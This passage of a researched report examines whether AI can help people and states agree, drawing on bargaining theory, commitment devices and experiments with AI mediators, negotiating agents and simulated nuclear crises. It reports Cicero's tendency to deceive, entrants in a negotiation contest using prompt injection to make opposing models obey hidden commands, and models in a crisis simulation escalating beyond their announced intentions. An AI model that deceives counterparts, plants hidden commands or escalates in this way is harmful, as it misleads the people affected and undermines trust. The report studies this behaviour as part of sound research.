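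Hammond and colleagues write that they "almost entirely neglect" the upsides of systems with many agents, which they say include help with cooperation. Their report therefore does not estimate whether AI will do more harm than good.

### A mathematical limit on bargaining

Private information can stop even ideal negotiators from making every worthwhile deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed this in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), which studied one seller, one buyer and one object. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. Suppose both values can be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Ideally, the object would change hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

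Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining rules can achieve this if both people are free to walk away and nobody else puts in money. With these values, the best possible rules produce a sale only when the object is worth at least 25 more to the buyer than to the seller.

One simple procedure reaches this limit. The buyer and the seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone when they choose their prices as follows:

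seller's price = ⅔ × seller's value + 25

buyer's price = ⅔ × buyer's value + 8⅓

If the object is worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 52 and the buyer offers about 48. They don't trade, although a sale would have gained them 20 in total. If the object is worth 70 to the buyer instead, the buyer offers 55 and they trade at about 53.

About 44% of worthwhile sales fail under these rules, but these are the sales with the least to gain. On this scale, the figures in Kang and Vondrák's *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (2019) come to an average possible gain of 16.7 per pair. The best rules capture 14.1 of that, or about 84%. Simply fixing the price at 50 and letting each person accept or refuse captures 75%.

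Rewarding honesty is expensive. One way to make people honest is to charge the buyer the value the seller reports and pay the seller the value the buyer reports, so that neither can get a better price by lying. But if the seller values the item at 40 and the buyer at 60, the buyer pays 40 and the seller receives 60. Somebody else has to supply the missing 20, which is the whole gain from the sale. The average subsidy is 16.7, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no smaller average subsidy would be enough.

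Their result applies to any bargaining procedure, because every procedure has an equivalent in which both people report their values honestly to a coordinator, who then bluffs for them as they would have done themselves. A confidential AI mediator of the sort Forethought proposes cannot overcome the limit if it has to rely on what the parties tell it. Smarter negotiators cannot overcome it either, because the theorem already assumes that both people bargain perfectly.

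AI could still help. Real negotiators may fall well short of the limit, in which case better advice could bring them closer to it. AI could also reduce the uncertainty that creates the limit. If both people had good evidence that the object was worth less than 50 to the seller and more than 50 to the buyer, a price of 50 would always work. The 84% figure applies to this particular kind of sale, not to treaties or wars.

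### Proving what you know

The parties can also get around the limit by proving their private information, which is sometimes easy. If strong countries can invite inspectors to see their armies, they will, and everyone will assume that a country that refuses is weak.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) explains why this can fail. In its example, adapted from earlier work on war, Country 1 is again unsure of Country 2's strength. Country 2 could let inspectors assess its army, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 would launch a surprise attack if it knew the location, but would not risk one on a guess. A strong Country 2 may therefore keep the inspectors out and end up in a war it could have prevented by proving its strength.

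They solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each country hands its decisions to a computer program that can examine the other country's program. Each program reveals its own country's secrets and carries out an agreed deal only if the other program will do the same. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes the other country. Country 2 can safely reveal its weak point because Country 1's program has already ruled out an attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that parties with such programs can reach fully efficient deals, including in the kind of sale where Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that ordinary bargaining cannot be fully efficient.

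Each program's choice depends on predicting the other's, so the predictions could loop forever. To prevent this, each program occasionally cooperates without checking. A cheat can exploit this, but only slightly if the unchecked cooperation is rare.

The assumptions are demanding. Each side needs to know that the code it inspects is the code that will make the decisions, and the code must reveal a party's strategy without giving away its secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a secure box that erases its contents if a copy tries to leak anything. Developers would probably have to cooperate to make their systems compatible, and the parties would still have to choose among several deals that could each be considered fair. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that no human institution or AI system had the necessary transparency and ability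 to make commitments, and they call their framework an idealised standard.

States face a further problem, because the model assumes that whatever a party discloses is true. Reading the code of a government's AI agent might show what the government had told it about the army. But the government could have lied to the agent, so someone would still have to inspect the army itself.

### Binding promises and binding threats

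Programs like these are commitment devices, which penalize or prevent going back on a promise or a threat. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Dafoe and colleagues use the game to show how a commitment can avert a disaster, but the payoffs in their example also imply that commitments can cause one.

| | Column swerves | Column drives straight |
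|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Row drives straight** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

If neither driver can commit and neither knows what the other will do, the game has an equilibrium in which each drives straight half the time. They crash in a quarter of their encounters, and each gets an average payoff of 0.75.

Now suppose Row can lock its steering wheel in full view of Column. Column's best response is to swerve, so Row gets 1.5 and Column gets 0.5. Row's commitment prevented a crash and raised the combined payoff from 1.5 to 2, but Column is worse off than before and would have liked to lock its own wheel first. If both drivers lock their wheels at the same time, they crash and both get 0. A technology that makes commitments easier therefore gives each side a reason to rush to commit before the other does.

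Row could use the same technology more kindly, by binding itself to swerve if and only if Column swerves. Column would then get 1 by swerving and 0 by driving straight, so both would swerve. But Row gets only 1 from this conditional promise and 1.5 from the plain threat, so a selfish Row will choose the threat. This is a good reason to prefer devices that need everyone's consent, since Column would never agree to let Row lock its own wheel.

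Hammond and colleagues give concrete examples. Criminals who lock up a victim's computer files will collect more ransoms if they can guarantee to restore the files after payment. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if an attack incapacitated its leaders. Not depending on the leaders made the threat more believable, but it also left little chance of stopping a launch made in error. AI could extend this problem to many other threats, because a threat carried out by a machine is most convincing when no human can intervene.

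### Proposed safeguards

For this reason, Hammond and colleagues want governments to decide which commitments AI agents may make, and to keep humans involved where the stakes are high, as American legislation on nuclear weapons already tries to do. They also want researchers to design commitments that agents can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change. Both measures make commitments less believable, because someone can cancel them.

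Human oversight may also fail. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. The system's operators had a minute to override it but trusted it.

Some of the other proposals would build trust without irrevocable commitments. If every agent had a permanent identity, it could gain a reputation, as sellers do in online marketplaces. An agent could also gain a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to accept the losses from doing so and then escape punishment. Cryptography might let outsiders check how an agent behaves without seeing its user's private data. People could also test an agent in simulations before dealing with it, though researchers had not yet studied this with real-world strategic agents.

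Hammond and colleagues also recommend testing agents together, since developers mostly test them one at a time. Companies may be reluctant to share their systems with competitors, so governments could help organise the tests. Governments could also pay for safety infrastructure that companies have little reason to provide, such as systems for reporting incidents. Hammond and colleagues suggest discouraging training methods that reward deception. They also point to stock exchanges, which halt trading automatically when prices move too fast. They want clearer rules on liability, because nobody might be legally responsible when an agent causes harm that neither its developer nor its user intended or could have foreseen.

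They also worry that if agents perform better with more computing power, wealthy people and organisations may get better deals simply because they can pay for more of it. They suggest that governments subsidise access to AI for others. This would achieve some of the broad distribution that the 2020 hypothesis requires, at least within a country.

Most of these safeguards are harder to apply between countries, because no court or regulator can stop a powerful state from automating its threats. Hammond and colleagues call for coordinated international oversight but note that such oversight has traditionally been slow in AI. Rival states would have to negotiate the limits themselves, and a state with a lead in commitment technology would have the least reason to accept them.

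## What experiments have found about AI and agreement

The best evidence that AI can help people agree comes from experiments in which people gave up nothing by agreeing. Results are weaker when people have money at stake. In simulated crises between states, AI agents have tended to escalate. None of these experiments tested AI in a real negotiation between governments.

### Agreeing on a statement

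Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator on more than 5,700 adults in the United Kingdom. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree.

For each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, about five people privately wrote their opinions. One language model drafted many statements for the group, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system then combined the predicted rankings like votes in an election. Members ranked the best statements themselves, wrote private criticisms of the winner and ranked the revised versions. A round took about 15 minutes, and the members never talked to each other.

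To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each as the mediator. These mediators received some training and a bonus each time the group liked their statement best. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine wrote longer statements, but members still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. This is a modest advantage over amateurs, and a professional mediator might have done better.

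Members' opinions also moved closer together. The researchers scored each group's agreement by subtracting the percentage on one side of a question from the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scored 60. The average score rose by about eight points. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 75 groups read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their scores did not change.

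However, opinions converged about as much in the rounds where members preferred the human mediator's statement. The benefit may therefore come from any good mediator, human or AI. In that case, AI's main advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds and could, in theory, handle hundreds of people at once.

The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. When a group disagreed, the minority made up 29% of it on average. Minority opinions had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

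Tessler and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Agreement rose again. They found some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of the nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but opinions on Brexit did not change.

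Critics have mostly attacked the system's aim rather than its results. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democracy. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes the scholar Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with real deliberation. According to Volpe, Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record disagreements as well as agreements.

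Volpe's objection matters less for bargaining, where the parties do want a deal. The bigger problem is that endorsing a statement committed nobody to anything, so people could agree on a paragraph about the minimum wage without having to pay that wage or live on it.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge much of this. They describe the machine's statements as proposals for people to accept, change or reject. They also write that the system relies on people reporting their opinions sincerely, and that some users might learn to manipulate the result by misreporting them. They say it is an open question whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes are real. The system therefore has no way yet to deal with the bluffing that Fearon described.

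### Settling a dispute

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) put a little money at stake and asked 164 people in the United States to play an online seller in a quarrel with a customer. The customer thinks the seller sent the wrong basketball jersey and wants a refund, and they have posted bad reviews of each other. The two can negotiate over the refund, the reviews and apologies.

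Sellers first divided 100 points among these issues to show how much each mattered to them. They earned $3.50 for taking part, plus a bonus of up to $3 if they got what they valued. They got no bonus if either side walked away. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the buyer. Each dispute had no mediator, another paid volunteer as mediator, or a mediator built on two versions of GPT-5.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended in a walk-away | Rate |
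|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 26 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Human volunteer | 50 | 29 | 58.0% |

The AI mediator had the lowest walk-away rate, but differences this small could easily be chance. With so few disputes, the figures are consistent with an AI mediator cutting the rate by roughly 25 percentage points, or raising it by 11, compared with no mediator. So the experiment doesn't show whether AI mediation produces more settlements.

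The evidence that the AI mediator calmed people was better. On a scale from 0 to 1, the negative emotion in sellers' messages fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator spoke to 0.18 just after. Human mediators had no significant effect. Another language model rated the emotions, and its ratings matched those of human judges moderately well for anger but hardly at all for fear or sadness. Fearon's account of war assumes rational leaders, so calming people would be a separate benefit from those his theory suggests.

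The AI mediator also proposed trade-offs far more often, after 38% of the messages on average, compared with 7% for the human mediators. It typically suggested a specific exchange, such as a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid for shipping, whereas a human might only say that both sides would have to compromise. The more the two sides' priorities differed, the better sellers did with the AI mediator relative to a human one. The two sides' combined score followed the same pattern, but the result fell just short of statistical significance.

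However, both kinds of mediator could see how many points each side had given to each issue, so the experiment left out the problem of private information. We can also learn little from it about disputes between two humans, or about how AI compares with trained mediators.

In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), 38 students prepared for a mock dispute between roommates by talking to either an AI or a human mediator for eight to ten minutes. The survey mainly measured the students' trust in the mediator and how ready they felt, which are easier to improve than the chance of a settlement.

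### Agents that bargain for people

Meta's Cicero (2022), a program that played Diplomacy, is the best-known early example of an AI negotiator. Payne (2026) writes in *AI Arms and Influence* that this line of research showed both impressive negotiating ability and a troubling tendency to deceive. Businesses have since used AI for real bargaining. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) report in *Advancing AI Negotiations* that Walmart began using an automated system in 2022 to renegotiate contracts with suppliers it could not have dealt with one by one.

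Vaccaro and colleagues, a team led from MIT, held a competition for AI negotiators. The 253 entrants, from more than 50 countries, each wrote instructions for an agent. Every agent negotiated against every other, in about 120,000 negotiations overall. In one task, the agents haggled over the price of a chair. In the other two, they played a landlord and tenant or a recruiter and job candidate, who had several issues to settle and could both gain by trading concessions.

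Agents whose instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, reached deals more often than colder agents but got less from the deals they made. Dominant agents got more from theirs. In tasks with several issues, the extra deals more than made up for the worse terms, so warm agents scored higher overall.

Entrants chose how warm to make their instructions, however, so those who wrote warm ones may also have written better ones in other ways. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the competition compared instructions rather than models. Some entrants also succeeded with prompt injection, in which an agent's message contains hidden or disguised commands that the other side's model follows. Human negotiators have no real equivalent of this weakness, and any government that sent an AI agent to bargain would have to worry about it.

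Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when one side has a better model. In December 2025 the company gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had its Claude models interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded on their behalf for a week without checking back. In the version of the market where employees exchanged the actual goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that got an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

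Anthropic ran three other versions of the market, in which the deals were only simulated. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus made about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each of these differences is about a fifth of the $12 median price. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

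The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice that they got worse deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. These results give some support to Hammond and colleagues' worry that people who can pay for better AI will get better deals, and suggest that people who get worse deals may not complain.

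Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to how often it sold things, or to the prices once Anthropic allowed for what people had originally asked for. That seems to conflict with the MIT competition, where dominant agents had an advantage. The difference may come from the models, the small sample or the fact that Anthropic's participants were colleagues trading household items. The number of deals also doesn't measure how many worthwhile trades the agents missed, which is the loss Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem describes.

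Two simulations gave different results on whether a stronger model earns its user more money. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) compared evenly matched buyers and sellers with unequal ones, and warned that people with weaker agents could systematically lose money. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied bargaining in supply chains and found that a more capable model did not necessarily earn the buyer more. The buyer's expected profit was $2,782 with GPT-4o-mini and $2,059 with the much stronger GPT-5.2, even though GPT-4o-mini failed to reach a deal in 15.4% of cases and made irrational deals in another 11.8%. The paper concludes that more capable models tend to divide the gains more evenly.

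If that holds elsewhere, it is good news for cooperation, though it gives buyers little reason to pay for the better model. Project Deal seems to be more relevant evidence on unequal agents, because it put stronger and weaker models in the same market and had them trade goods that people actually owned. But it was a small pilot among volunteers from one company.

### Simulated crises

Experiments on conflict between states have used AI agents as national leaders. Hammond and colleagues cited an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues. Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, writes that several language models tended to escalate the simplified conflicts in that study. Payne also describes a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models acted more aggressively than national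 security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

Those models are now obsolete, and Payne's own simulation used newer ones: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each of 21 games, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear exchange. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one without telling the opponent.

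The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached three levels of escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear weapons used | Strategic nuclear strike threatened | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of the simulated accidents, although it had already chosen extreme actions. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model picked one, even when it was losing. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

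GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game it mostly showed restraint for 18 turns, then on the last turn chose a large nuclear campaign that an accident turned into all-out war. Claude did what it announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but at nuclear levels it usually went further than it had announced. Each model's good record at low stakes was therefore a poor guide to what it would do in a serious crisis.

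Payne also found that threats provoked retaliation more often than compliance, and that conflict escalated faster when both sides found each other credible. These findings cast some doubt on the hope that more believable communication will keep the peace. In Fearon's theory, a believable warning helps because it leads the other side to make a better offer, but the models in Payne's study never made one.

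The simulation shows that capable models will not necessarily look for a compromise if their instructions describe a contest. It is not a forecast of how AI would advise a government. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, so the rules gave a model little reason to settle. In some scenarios, the instructions included a warning that a leader who backed down could lose allies. The simulation also had no human players for comparison, and developers have since released newer models.

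### Shared resources

For *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, a simulation in which agents repeatedly decide how much of a shared resource to take. If they take too much, it runs out and everyone loses, a problem similar to those that fishing and climate agreements address. All but the most powerful models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best model had a survival rate below 54%. Communication between the agents was key to success.

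The agents could do badly from lack of foresight as well as greed. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a remedy researchers have tested, telling each agent how much everyone can take before the stock starts to shrink. The simulation is easier than real diplomacy in that its five agents are copies of the same model and have no principals to answer to, whereas governments would send different agents with conflicting instructions.

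The 54% figure describes models from early 2024 and does not show how current models perform. In September 2026, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* extended GovSim to examine whether agents could change their own rules as the resource ran out.

### AI in real diplomacy

Some diplomats already use AI. Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential envoy, said in November 2026 that it helps in preparing for international negotiations, according to Glas Srpske's *Dmitrijev* (2026). *A Peace Negotiator’s Guide to AI* (2026), a newsletter from the Open Knowledge Foundation, announced a course on AI for people who mediate conflicts.

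António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that technology can support dialogue and mediation but cannot replace the human relationships and trust on which peace depends. *ONU expresa preocupación por efectos de IA en procesos de paz* (Arcia, 2026) reports a warning that a manipulated voice message or video could derail a peace process. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Parties that cannot agree on what is real cannot agree on peace." AI could therefore widen the differences in belief that optimists hope it will narrow.

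None of these accounts measures whether AI made an agreement more likely or changed its terms. Dmitriev's remark is one negotiator's opinion, and a government that prepares better may drive a harder bargain. The Habermas Machine's developers call its use in negotiations between countries speculative, and suggest that it might handle only the first phase, leaving the details of high-stakes agreements to existing methods. The Cooperative AI Foundation's humanitarian project at Harvard should come closer to testing AI's effect on agreements.
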